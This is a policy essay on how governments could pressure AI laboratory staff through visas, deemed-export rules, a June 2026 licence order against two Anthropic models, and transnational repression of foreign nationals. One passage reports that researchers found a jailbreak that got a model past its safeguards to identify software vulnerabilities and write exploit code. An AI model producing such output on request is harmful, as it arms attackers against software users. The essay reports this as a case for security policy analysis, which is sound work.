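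Direct testimony from visa holders in technology is scarce. In Context's *Tech layoffs cause havoc for Indian workers in the United States*, a former engineering director said that staff on the L-1, the visa for transfers within a multinational, "don't really have an equal right to protest". The director was talking about missed promotions and pay, and feared the employer's reaction, not the government's.

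Visa trouble can also push people to organise. The Tech Workers Coalition (2025) described a workplace where a union campaign grew out of one worker's complaint that the employer had delayed their green card papers. A panellist said that people with a union "become less scared to speak up". This is only one workplace, and the dispute was with an employer rather than a government, but it suggests that threats to a visa do not always silence people.

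#### Who signs open letters

Employees of AI firms have often opposed their employers' decisions in open letters. If visa holders were underrepresented among the signatories, that would be good evidence that they were staying silent, but nobody has published the figures needed to check.

The largest recent letter appeared in February 2026, when employees of Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to refuse to let the US military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Anthropic had already refused. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the organisers verified signatures but let people sign anonymously. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatories, almost 400 of them from Google and about half of them anonymous. Fortune (2026) reported that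 the total later approached 900. Acting in a personal capacity, some employees also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

Visa holders had an obvious reason to sign anonymously or not at all, since the letter opposed the government that would decide their next renewal. But citizens might have done the same to avoid a quarrel with a manager or to keep a chance of government work. Nobody can separate these motives without knowing how many named and how many anonymous signatories were on visas.

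The share of signatories who stay anonymous is weak evidence of fear over immigration status. In a letter from the month before, more than 450 technology workers called on their chief executives to cancel contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. About 270 gave their names, according to TechRepublic's *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs*, and the other 40 percent or so did not. If fear over immigration status drove anonymity, a letter against ICE should probably have had a larger anonymous share than one about military AI, but it had a smaller one. However, the signatories came from different companies, and those who explained why they stayed anonymous mentioned professional retaliation. Google had dismissed more than two dozen employees in 2024 after sit-ins over an Israeli government contract.

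A better test would compare the share of visa holders among named signatories, anonymous signatories and all employees at the same firm. The organisers could collect this data, but a list of visa holders who had opposed the government would be dangerous to keep.

#### Resignation

Employees can also object by resigning. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the dispute about military use, according to Fortune. Someone on an H-1B who did the same would normally have 60 days to find another sponsor. This makes it harder for visa holders to resign in protest, and the jump in job changes after workers receive green cards is consistent with that.

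A state trying to overcome an employee's objection may gain as much if she leaves the country as if she complies. If the only person who would have voted against a release has to give up her role and move to Vancouver, the release goes ahead even though she still opposes it. The firm could prevent this by letting her keep her role from abroad, if the law allowed her to do the work there.

### Firms that gave way to protect their staff

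Governments have moved technology companies by threatening their employees, and the best-documented cases involved arrest, not visas.

In September 2021 the Russian government wanted Apple and Google to remove an app from their stores. Allies of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, had built it to tell voters which candidate in each district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. For weeks the companies resisted official demands, and the government then threatened to prosecute individual employees in Russia. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that agents had gone to the Moscow home of Google's most senior executive there and given her 24 hours to have the app taken down or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the agents came to her room. Apple's main representative in Moscow went through something similar. Both companies removed the app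 on September 17, the first day of voting.

In February 2021, the Indian government ordered Twitter to block accounts that had posted about mass protests by farmers. Twitter blocked some of them but restored them within hours. Officials then warned that its employees in India could go to prison for up to seven years. The company took action against more than 500 accounts, suspending some, and hid others from users in India. It refused to block journalists, activists and politicians. The threat therefore got the government much of what it wanted, although Twitter said that many of the accounts it acted against had broken its own rules.

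Brazil's dispute with X, formerly Twitter, turned out differently. In August 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court threatened to arrest the company's legal representative in Brazil unless X obeyed his orders to block certain accounts. X closed its Brazilian office, saying that it wanted to protect its staff, and kept the accounts online. Moraes then had the whole service blocked because X no longer had a legal representative in the country. The loss of more than 20 million users led X to block the accounts and appoint a representative in September. It paid its fines in early October, and Moraes let the service return a few days later.

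These cases were coercion in the sense used here, whether or not the demands were lawful, because each government backed a demand with a threat of harm. The effect of each threat on the outcome is less certain, since Russian courts had also fined Google and the Indian government could have blocked Twitter altogether. In the Russian case, the companies gave in within hours of the visits, which is strong evidence that the threats to staff mattered.

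The executive in Moscow was useful to the Russian government because Google's leaders in California cared what happened to her, or at least feared the consequences of abandoning her. The people threatened did not need system access or a vote on company decisions, and a recruiter would have been almost as useful. This widens the fourth condition for coercion, that an employee must have something the state can use. When a state openly threatens an employee to influence her employer, the employer's concern for her is enough.

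The same mechanism could work with visas, since a firm may also care about an engineer who is about to lose her home and career. But losing a visa does much less harm than going to prison in Russia, partly because the employee may be able to keep working elsewhere. OpenAI's Kai Chen planned to work from Vancouver after the US refused his green card. An AI firm with offices in London or Toronto can soften many visa refusals by moving the employee, so a threat to one visa will probably not change a decision worth billions of dollars.

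Other differences make visas more useful to a host government. Google could have ended the threat to its executive by getting her out of Russia, but when a government threatens someone's visa, having to leave the country is the harm. X could close its office in Brazil and keep its business elsewhere, but a laboratory with its headquarters, most of its researchers and much of its computing power in the United States does not have that option. A government can also threaten far more people through immigration than through arrest, with little difficulty and in a lawful form.

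Visa pressure is also easier to hide. A visit from two agents to a hotel room is easy to recognize as pressure, but when a visa renewal takes seven months, the firm cannot tell whether someone is sending it a message or the office is just slow. This ambiguity protects officials from courts and newspapers, but it also weakens the threat, because a firm that does not know of a demand cannot meet it. Officials who want a particular decision have to tell someone what they want, and that creates evidence.

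A firm can also give in by keeping quiet, which is harder to detect than removing an app. In September 2025 about 25 members of the Alphabet Workers Union protested outside Google's offices in Manhattan because the company had not publicly opposed the new $100,000 H-1B fee. Google had sent its staff an urgent memo about the fee, according to Storyboard18's *Google workers protest $100,000 H-1B visa fee hike, accuse firm of silence* (2025). Google may have feared retaliation or thought that private lobbying would work better. Companies are harder to single out when they object through a trade association. A year later TechNet, an association whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic, asked the government to withdraw the second proposed fee, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

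### When the number of exposed employees matters

Whether a firm becomes more vulnerable with each exposed employee depends on what the state wants. The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often employees yield to pressure.

Suppose any one of *n* exposed employees could leak an unpublished training method, and each has a 2 percent chance of yielding to pressure, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold out is 0.98^*n*, so the chance that at least one yields is 1 − 0.98^*n*. That is 18 percent for 10 people, 51 percent for 35, and 64 percent for 50.

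Only people who know the method and whom the state can threaten count towards *n*. Sharing the method with 40 more engineers whom the state can threaten would change the result, but hiring 40 more recruiters on visas would not.

The formula also assumes that the state puts pressure on everyone, which would be reckless if it wanted to keep the operation secret. If each of 50 people had a 20 percent chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody reported it would be about one in 70,000. A careful intelligence officer would approach one or two people who seemed likely to yield. A large exposed group would still help by giving the officer more people to choose from.

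Decisions that need several people are harder for a state to control. Suppose a committee of nine needs five votes to release a model, and a state that wants the release can threaten four of the members. Even if all four yield, the state is one vote short. The pressure could still decide the outcome if at least one of the other five already favours release.

The committee's voting rule matters as much as the number of exposed members. If release requires everyone's consent, a state can block it by controlling one vote, but has to win over every objector to make it go ahead. The engineer in San Francisco is a more attractive target than any committee member because the firm cannot release a model until she approves its test results. If she is the only one who objects, a state that wants the model released needs to threaten only her.

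Visa holders may also be less common on such committees than in the engineering teams below them. Wright's finding that promotions fall after a PERM filing suggests that some engineers in the green card queue reach senior posts later than their colleagues. At firms where visa holders are less common on these committees, a state could use visa pressure more effectively to steal secrets than to influence committee votes.

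#### When everyone comes under pressure at once

The assumption that people yield independently is least plausible for visas, because one policy can affect all the foreign staff on the same day. Technology companies urged foreign employees who were travelling to return to the United States before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The warnings that Fortune (2025) reviewed did not distinguish between temporary visa holders and green card holders. Fortune (2026) reported that a single US order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it.

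The opposite extreme from independence is that either all the exposed employees yield or none does. Each person's probability of yielding stays at 2 percent in the table, and only this assumption changes. The last row is for a hypothetical committee on which seven of the nine members are exposed.

| Outcome the state wants | Each person yields independently | All yield together or none does |
|---|---|---|
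| At least one leak from 10 people | 18% | 2% |
| At least one leak from 50 people | 64% | 2% |
| At least five of seven exposed voters yield | About 1 in 15 million | 2% |

If each person's chance of yielding stays the same, a leak is less likely when people yield together, because those who would have yielded on different occasions now all yield on the same rare one. Yielding together also makes control of the committee far more likely, so a large committee gives a firm's decisions little protection if one announcement can frighten most of its members.

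A real policy change would probably also make each person more likely to leak. If each person's probability rose from 2 to 10 percent and people still decided independently, the chance of at least one leak among 10 people would be 65 percent. But a public rule is a poor way to obtain a secret, because it alerts the firm and frightens many people who know nothing useful. It suits a government that wants the firm to change its public conduct, because the firm's leaders can see how many of their staff depend on the government's next decision.

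### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic warned of visa actions against its staff in the registration statement it made public on October 26, 2026. US companies must file this document, known as an S-1, before they first sell shares to the public. Rahman reports that the company said its positions on AI policy could lead government bodies to target it "disproportionately or selectively". The possible results it listed also included investigations, enforcement and licensing restrictions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026), the company also mentioned unfavourable treatment in government contracts and security clearances.

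Anthropic's warning describes a government that singles out one company's employees because of what the company says. The usual complaint is that immigration rules make hiring harder, which affects every employer in the industry. Anthropic made that complaint too, in a separate passage about limits on "the flow of professional and technical talent", and Meta's annual reports have included a similar one for years.

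The warning is weak evidence that officials plan to do this. Shareholders can sue a company that failed to disclose a risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list every harm they can imagine. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared the risk sections of several technology companies' share offerings and found that Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600. The visa warning is a few words in a document that also covers biological weapons and nationalisation.

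Anthropic also did not report that officials had taken any such action. EconoTimes notes that the company named no administration, described no visa case involving an employee and gave no figure for the staff who might be affected. Investors can learn something from that omission, because a company can mislead them by describing a harm that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on that ground. If officials had already begun a serious campaign of visa refusals against Anthropic's staff, the company's lawyers would have had a strong reason to disclose it. But a single suspicious delay might have seemed too small or too uncertain to mention.

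In the rest of the political section, Anthropic said that its positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism from influential politicians, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It also described disputes already under way, including its court case over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. Because the government has already punished Anthropic in one way, the company has more reason than most to fear that it will be punished in another.

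Anthropic told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken publicly on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. Fear for its employees' visas has so far not stopped the company from speaking publicly, but nobody outside it knows whether that fear has affected particular decisions.

Other technology companies warn investors about governments in more general terms. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that such warnings are common, especially among government contractors. It cites SpaceX, which now also develops AI models and wrote in its filing about the need for strong government relationships. No other AI developer is known to have told investors that officials might use visas against its staff. Rivals may face less danger because they have quarrelled less with the administration, or they may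 not want to give officials the idea. Developers that have never offered shares to the public have not had to write such a filing.

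## Barring staff from AI models by nationality

A government can also leave a foreign engineer's visa in place but forbid her employer to let her work on its AI models. She can then no longer do her job, but she keeps her home and her right to stay. She usually keeps her salary too, because a firm must generally go on paying an H-1B worker even when it has no work for her. US law makes this possible because showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied that idea to two of Anthropic's models, and for 18 days the company could not let its foreign staff use them.

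### The deemed-export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, treats passing "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. The bureau calls this a deemed export in its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024).

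Technology here means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, such as the steps for making an advanced chip. Source code is a program as people write it. The rule doesn't cover object code, the version a computer runs, which reveals much less about how the program works. It also doesn't cover published research.

Model weights fit these categories badly because a person who reads them learns almost nothing. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control as part of its "AI diffusion" rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive*, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Until June 2026, Anthropic needed no licence to give foreigners access to its models.

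A model's output can still fall under the rule. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the example of pre-release tests of whether a model can help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. If the engineer in San Francisco runs such a test and the model answers well, the answer may be controlled technology, and her firm may have exported it to India by letting her read it. The firm cannot always know before the test whether the answer will be controlled.

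Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology is released when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or when someone tells her about it in speech or writing. Seeing a design on a colleague's screen or discussing it over lunch could therefore count as a release. A colleague who causes a release by sharing a password needs the same authorisation as one who hands over the file.

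The rule does not apply to US citizens, green card holders, refugees or people with asylum, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. It applies to everyone else, including people on student visas, H-1Bs and O-1s, based on the country where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. In the bureau's example, an Indian who becomes British counts as British even if she keeps her Indian citizenship.

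The green card queue goes by country of birth and the staff bar goes by citizenship, so an engineer born in India who holds a British passport would be Indian under the first and British under the second. Neither test measures whether a home government can pressure her. The bar would treat a Chinese-born engineer with a new British passport as British, even if she has parents in Shanghai through whom the Chinese government could pressure her.

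A firm needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee only if it would need one to send that technology to the employee's country, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* explains. Each application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials read for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. They can attach conditions to an approval. Until they decide, the firm must keep the employee away from the controlled work, so delaying an application gives an official much the same power over the employee as delaying a visa renewal.

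Cases involving Chinese nationals are the hardest. The exceptions that let firms share some technology with nationals of partner countries do not extend to China, so employers of Chinese nationals more often have to apply for a licence. If the information falls under the separate, stricter rules on arms, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals altogether. A laboratory may not know in advance which rules will cover a model's answer. Just Security suggests keeping Chinese nationals out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, while letting them use the model for other work. Firms in other industries handle such limits through a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may have access to what.

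The rule doesn't apply to green card holders, so among Chinese staff it mainly affects recent arrivals. Indians wait much longer for a green card and can remain foreign persons for most of a career, though exports to India need a licence less often than exports to China.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had additional safeguards that blocked most requests for this kind of work.

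Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) published the following month.

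Anthropic took both models offline for all users that night because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Checking its own staff was simpler, because US employers must check every new employee's right to work. The company confirmed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order also covered its foreign employees.

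The order went far beyond the usual rule, as a few examples show.

| Employee | Country that counts | Usual rule | June 12 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None | No licence | No licence, if "foreign person" had its usual meaning |
| Indian-born British citizen on an H-1B | United Kingdom | Licence only for technology controlled for the UK | Licence |
| Indian citizen on an H-1B | India | Licence only for technology controlled for India | Licence |
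| Chinese citizen on an O-1 | China | Licence for technology controlled for China, with no partner-country exception | Licence |

Anthropic and most news reports described the order as a ban on all "foreign nationals", which would include green card holders. But Lutnick's term, as quoted in News Times, normally excludes them.

The order also extended to other companies' employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that they could make a deemed export themselves if a foreign employee used a tool that included one of the models. The law firm called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

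Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a single firm that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Its legal basis was doubtful. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites export-control experts who said the regulations do not cover remote access, which is how nearly everyone uses an AI model. A customer in Paris who types a question receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on a server.

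In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives also questioned whether Commerce had consulted other agencies or given public notice. The law requires both before the department identifies an emerging technology for control.

Anthropic complied and negotiated. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. The company could still have argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or was punishing it for its opinions.

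### Security measure or punishment

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that got around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

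Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had told Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (The State of AI, *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic*, 2026). In a senior official's view, the company's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

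Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A person close to the company told Freifeld and Shepardson that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's work, it found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. One of them, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, so a US order could not stop China's intelligence services from using it.

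In an open letter, cybersecurity executives and researchers asked the government to lift the order. The letter had more than 80 signatures at first and over 150 within days. The signatories argued that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took a useful tool from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They also wanted future decisions on AI risk to follow an open and scientific process.

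Some critics suspected the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Combs (2026) raised the possibility in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, published three days after the order. NDTV reported that one Anthropic employee wondered when it would start to feel as if the government did not want the company to exist.

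The order's scope partly supports the critics. Cutting off Anthropic's Canadian engineers does little to keep a model from Chinese spies, and an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. But export law lets Commerce restrict who receives a technology, and it is poorly suited to recalling an unsafe product from Americans. Officials who wanted Fable 5 off the market quickly may have chosen a nationality rule because they had no better legal option, knowing or hoping that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

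Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, proposed that if the restrictions were policy rather than retribution, other laboratories would face them too. Within weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, Semafor reported, and OpenAI did so with GPT-5.6. This similar request makes pure retribution less likely. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, and the order covered its staff as well as its customers and carried criminal penalties. Most likely, officials had a real security concern and treated Anthropic more harshly because they already distrusted it.

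### The settlement

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

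Lutnick withdrew the whole licence requirement on June 30, including the part on deemed exports, and Anthropic restored access the next day. His letter, according to Spencer Fane, listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

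Anthropic said its concessions included a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. It also promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks.

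Some of this was already under way, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. The Commerce Department had shut down the model, but Anthropic reported that the department's own testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Relations then improved. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, had taken over much of the contact with officials, and Lutnick addressed the June 30 letter to him instead of Amodei. In September Lutnick said the administration trusted the company because "they've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

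### Plans for a wider ban on foreign staff

Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials considered barring foreign employees at US laboratories from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on June 2. The order disclaimed any compulsory licensing of AI models, but ten days later Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on one company.

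The Information reported on the reaction in *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*. According to The State of AI, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that weekend that the company had argued forcefully to the government that AI leadership depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. His message is consistent with the claim that officials were discussing limits on foreign staff, but it does not show how far the plan had got or who supported it.

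After June the government's known interventions concentrated on customers and releases. In July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, described a new process for advanced models in August, many of whose details were confidential. In Congress, Representative Josh Gottheimer said he was preparing a bill to make testing of frontier models compulsory, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

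Concern about foreign spies has grown. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies to defend themselves against state espionage. This hiring could revive the case for a ban on foreign staff, or it could give officials enough confidence in the laboratories' own security to do without one. Either way, export law would not excuse a firm that simply stopped hiring foreigners.

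### Whether the order was coercion

The order meets the definition of coercion because officials attached a demand to it. According to Sacks, they had told Amodei beforehand to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it. Sacks also hoped that Anthropic would fix the safety problem and that the government would then lift the control, InfoQ (2026) reported. Anthropic denied that the problem justified the order but changed its safeguards, and the controls ended.

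Few people would object if a food regulator did something similar and closed a restaurant until the owner repaired the kitchen, but a restaurant owner can usually read the rules in advance and appeal. Anthropic had neither protection, and the June 30 letter leaves it under threat if officials decide it has broken its commitments.

The Anthropic case is stronger evidence of state control over AI models than Microsoft's suspension from the green card programme. Vice President Vance wanted Microsoft to hire more Americans, while officials used a restriction based on nationality to change how an Anthropic model behaves and to get earlier access to future models.

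The share of foreigners on Anthropic's staff probably had little to do with its decision to settle. If every employee had been American, the company would still have had to take the models away from hundreds of millions of customers, because it could not tell which of them were foreign. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a long shutdown of its best products would have frightened investors. Losing the work of its foreign engineers also hurt the company, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

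An order that covered only employees, like the one officials reportedly floated, would let customers keep their access. The harm to the firm would depend on how many of the people who build and test its models are foreign persons. Suppose 100 engineers work on an unreleased model. If five are foreign persons, the firm can reassign their work while it applies for licences. If 40 are, the project may stop, and the firm has a strong reason to accept whatever officials want in return for quick approvals. The firm could reduce this risk by helping staff get green cards sooner, but officials also control how quickly those are issued.

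Dependence on foreign staff also gives firms a reason to oppose restrictions on them. The industry apparently defeated the proposed ban before June 2. Officials were then threatening every laboratory, and the laboratories could object together, whereas Anthropic faced its order alone. A government that wanted concessions would therefore do better to restrict one firm's foreign staff than the whole industry's.

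Such an order could also remove a person who is blocking a decision. If the engineer in San Francisco cannot use a model, she cannot test it, and her firm will have to let someone else approve the release. Officials who wanted the model released would then not have to rely on a threat she might resist, as long as her replacement was less cautious.

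## How home governments reach their nationals abroad

A home government has to pressure an engineer abroad through something she still needs from it, such as a passport, or someone she has left behind, such as a parent. It cannot refuse her a US visa or bar her from an AI model. Researchers use the term "transnational repression" for a government's threats and force against its own people abroad. The most widely used figures on it come from Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political rights.

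Freedom House recorded 1,219 incidents of repression abroad between 2014 and 2024, carried out by 48 governments in 103 countries. China was responsible for 272, more than any other state. The count covers only physical acts that became public, such as killings, assaults, detentions and deportations. It leaves out refused passports and threats to relatives, which are probably far more common and which an engineer in San Francisco is more likely to face. Most of the victims were dissidents, journalists or members of persecuted minorities whose governments wanted them silent or back home. Although the figures are good evidence of what some states are willing to do, they are therefore poor evidence of how often those states target engineers.

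### Passports and exit bans

Some governments openly attach conditions to passports. Eritrean embassies have withheld services from citizens who do not pay a 2 percent tax on their foreign income. In September 2023 Belarus stopped its embassies from renewing passports, so Belarusians abroad must go home for a new one, and those who opposed the government risk arrest when they do. The Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, reported in 2020 that Chinese consulates had told Uyghurs they could renew their passports only in China. Freedom House found in 2024 that at least 55 governments had restricted the movement of people they considered a threat, through passports, travel bans or similar means.

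Refusing to renew a passport does the most harm to someone on temporary status. US rules require temporary workers to keep their passports valid, and border officers often admit them only until the passport expires. A consulate that will not renew an H-1B worker's passport can therefore endanger her right to stay in the United States, even if no US official wants her to leave. A green card holder can stay without a foreign passport and can apply for a US travel document.

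Some home governments can still put pressure on people who have given up their citizenship. India does not allow dual nationality, but it gives former citizens and their descendants a card that lets them visit and live there freely. It cancelled more than 100 of these cards between 2014 and 2023, according to figures obtained by the Indian news site Article 14. Human Rights Watch found that some of the people affected had criticised the government. If an engineer in San Francisco became an American citizen, India could still make it hard for her to visit a brother there by cancelling her card.

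An exit ban stops someone visiting home from leaving again. Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group, counted 15 Chinese laws in 2023 that allow such bans. The legal scholars Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen found 128 cases of China preventing foreigners from leaving between 1995 and 2019, often over business disputes. In July 2025 China confirmed that it had stopped Chenyue Mao, a Shanghai-born American banker at Wells Fargo, from leaving, and said she was involved in a criminal case.

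China has also used exit bans to pressure a traveler's relatives abroad. In 2018 Victor and Cynthia Liu, two young Americans, flew to China to visit family and could not leave for three years. Police told them they were not suspected of any crime. Officials wanted their father, a former bank executive accused of fraud, to return and face charges. He did not return, and China let his children go in 2021. The case shows that US citizenship does not protect a visitor from an exit ban, and that a person abroad can refuse to return even when his children are being held.

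An engineer can avoid an exit ban by not returning to their home country, but this may mean missing a parent's last illness. It also does not protect relatives who live there.

### Travel limits on Chinese AI staff

China has begun to guard against losing some AI researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that the US might detain them and use them in negotiations. The Information reported in March 2025 that some employees of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI laboratory, could not travel freely because its parent company was holding their passports.

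These reports rest on unnamed sources and describe people who live and work in China. China's aim seems to be to keep knowledge in the country. The reports do not establish that it presses researchers at American laboratories to bring knowledge back. But a Chinese researcher at one of those laboratories can reasonably conclude that officials might take an interest in her if she went home for the new year.

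Manus is a closer parallel, because its founders had moved abroad. Chinese entrepreneurs started the company, which makes an AI agent, and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed that December to buy it for more than $2 billion, and Chinese officials began reviewing the sale. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then told them not to leave the country. In April the government prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it.

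Here a home government restricted the movement of an AI company's leaders while it decided what the company could do. The founders were still within its reach after moving to Singapore, since they went to Beijing when officials called them. It is less clear how much the travel ban contributed to the outcome. China also claimed a legal power to review the sale, which would have given the founders reason to cooperate even if they had been free to leave. Detaining an ordinary engineer would also give a government much less leverage than detaining a founder, because an engineer cannot cancel a merger.

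### Pressure on relatives

Political scientists Fiona Adamson and Gerasimos Tsourapas call threats against family members "coercion by proxy". Local police need only visit or telephone the relatives, and the tactic works even on people who never travel home. In 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published interviews with 105 people in 23 countries whom the Chinese authorities had targeted. Half of them said police or state security officers had questioned or intimidated their relatives.

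Amnesty International interviewed 32 students from mainland China and Hong Kong at universities in Europe and North America for a 2024 report. Nearly a third said officials had harassed their families to stop the students from criticising the government. Police had threatened to take away relatives' passports, have them fired or stop their pensions. These threats resemble the one to the Indian engineer's brother and his business licence.

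Most of these people were activists or had attended protests, and officials wanted them to stop. Demands for information are rarer in the evidence, but David Tobin, who studies the Uyghur diaspora at the University of Sheffield, has found some. The BBC reported in 2023 that two-thirds of the 48 Uyghurs in Britain who answered his survey said Chinese police had contacted them directly. The police told them to spy on other Uyghurs, give up campaigning or stop speaking to journalists. One man said officers had arranged calls with his mother and asked him to report on activists' meetings.

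A state that can make a man in London report on his friends by putting pressure on his mother could use the same method to ask an employee for a file. Whether states do this at AI firms can only be inferred. People who answer a survey about harassment are likely to have experienced it, and China treats Uyghurs far more harshly than it treats the families of most software engineers. Foreign intelligence services can also get information without threats. Saudi Arabia, for instance, paid a Twitter employee who gave it information about dissidents.

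### Scholarships with a duty to return

Some researchers go abroad with obligations to their home government. The China Scholarship Council, a state body, pays for study abroad on condition that graduates return to China for two years. Those who break the agreement must repay the money plus a 30 percent penalty. The council also requires guarantors in China, often relatives, who are liable for the debt if the student does not pay. CSET estimated in 2020 that the council was supporting about 65,000 students abroad, roughly 7 percent of all Chinese students overseas.

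The debt itself gives officials little leverage over someone with a job at a leading AI laboratory, who could repay it with a few months' salary. The guarantors give them more, because an official who wants to talk to a researcher in California has a signed list of people in China who have agreed to be responsible for her. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and the newsroom Correctiv reported in 2023 that the contracts also required loyalty to the state and regular contact with Chinese diplomats. The contact requirement gives officials an ordinary reason to stay in touch, but it is not evidence that they ask for secrets.

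A government can also call its students home over a diplomatic dispute that they did not cause and cannot settle. In August 2018 Saudi Arabia ordered thousands of scholarship holders to leave Canada after the Canadian foreign ministry criticised Saudi arrests of activists.

### China's National Intelligence Law

US officials who worry about Chinese staff usually cite China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017. Five of its articles matter most here.

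| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 7 | All organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and keep its secrets |
| 8 | Intelligence work must follow the law and respect people's rights |
| 10 | Intelligence agencies may use the means they need inside and outside China |
| 14 | Agencies may ask organisations and citizens for help |
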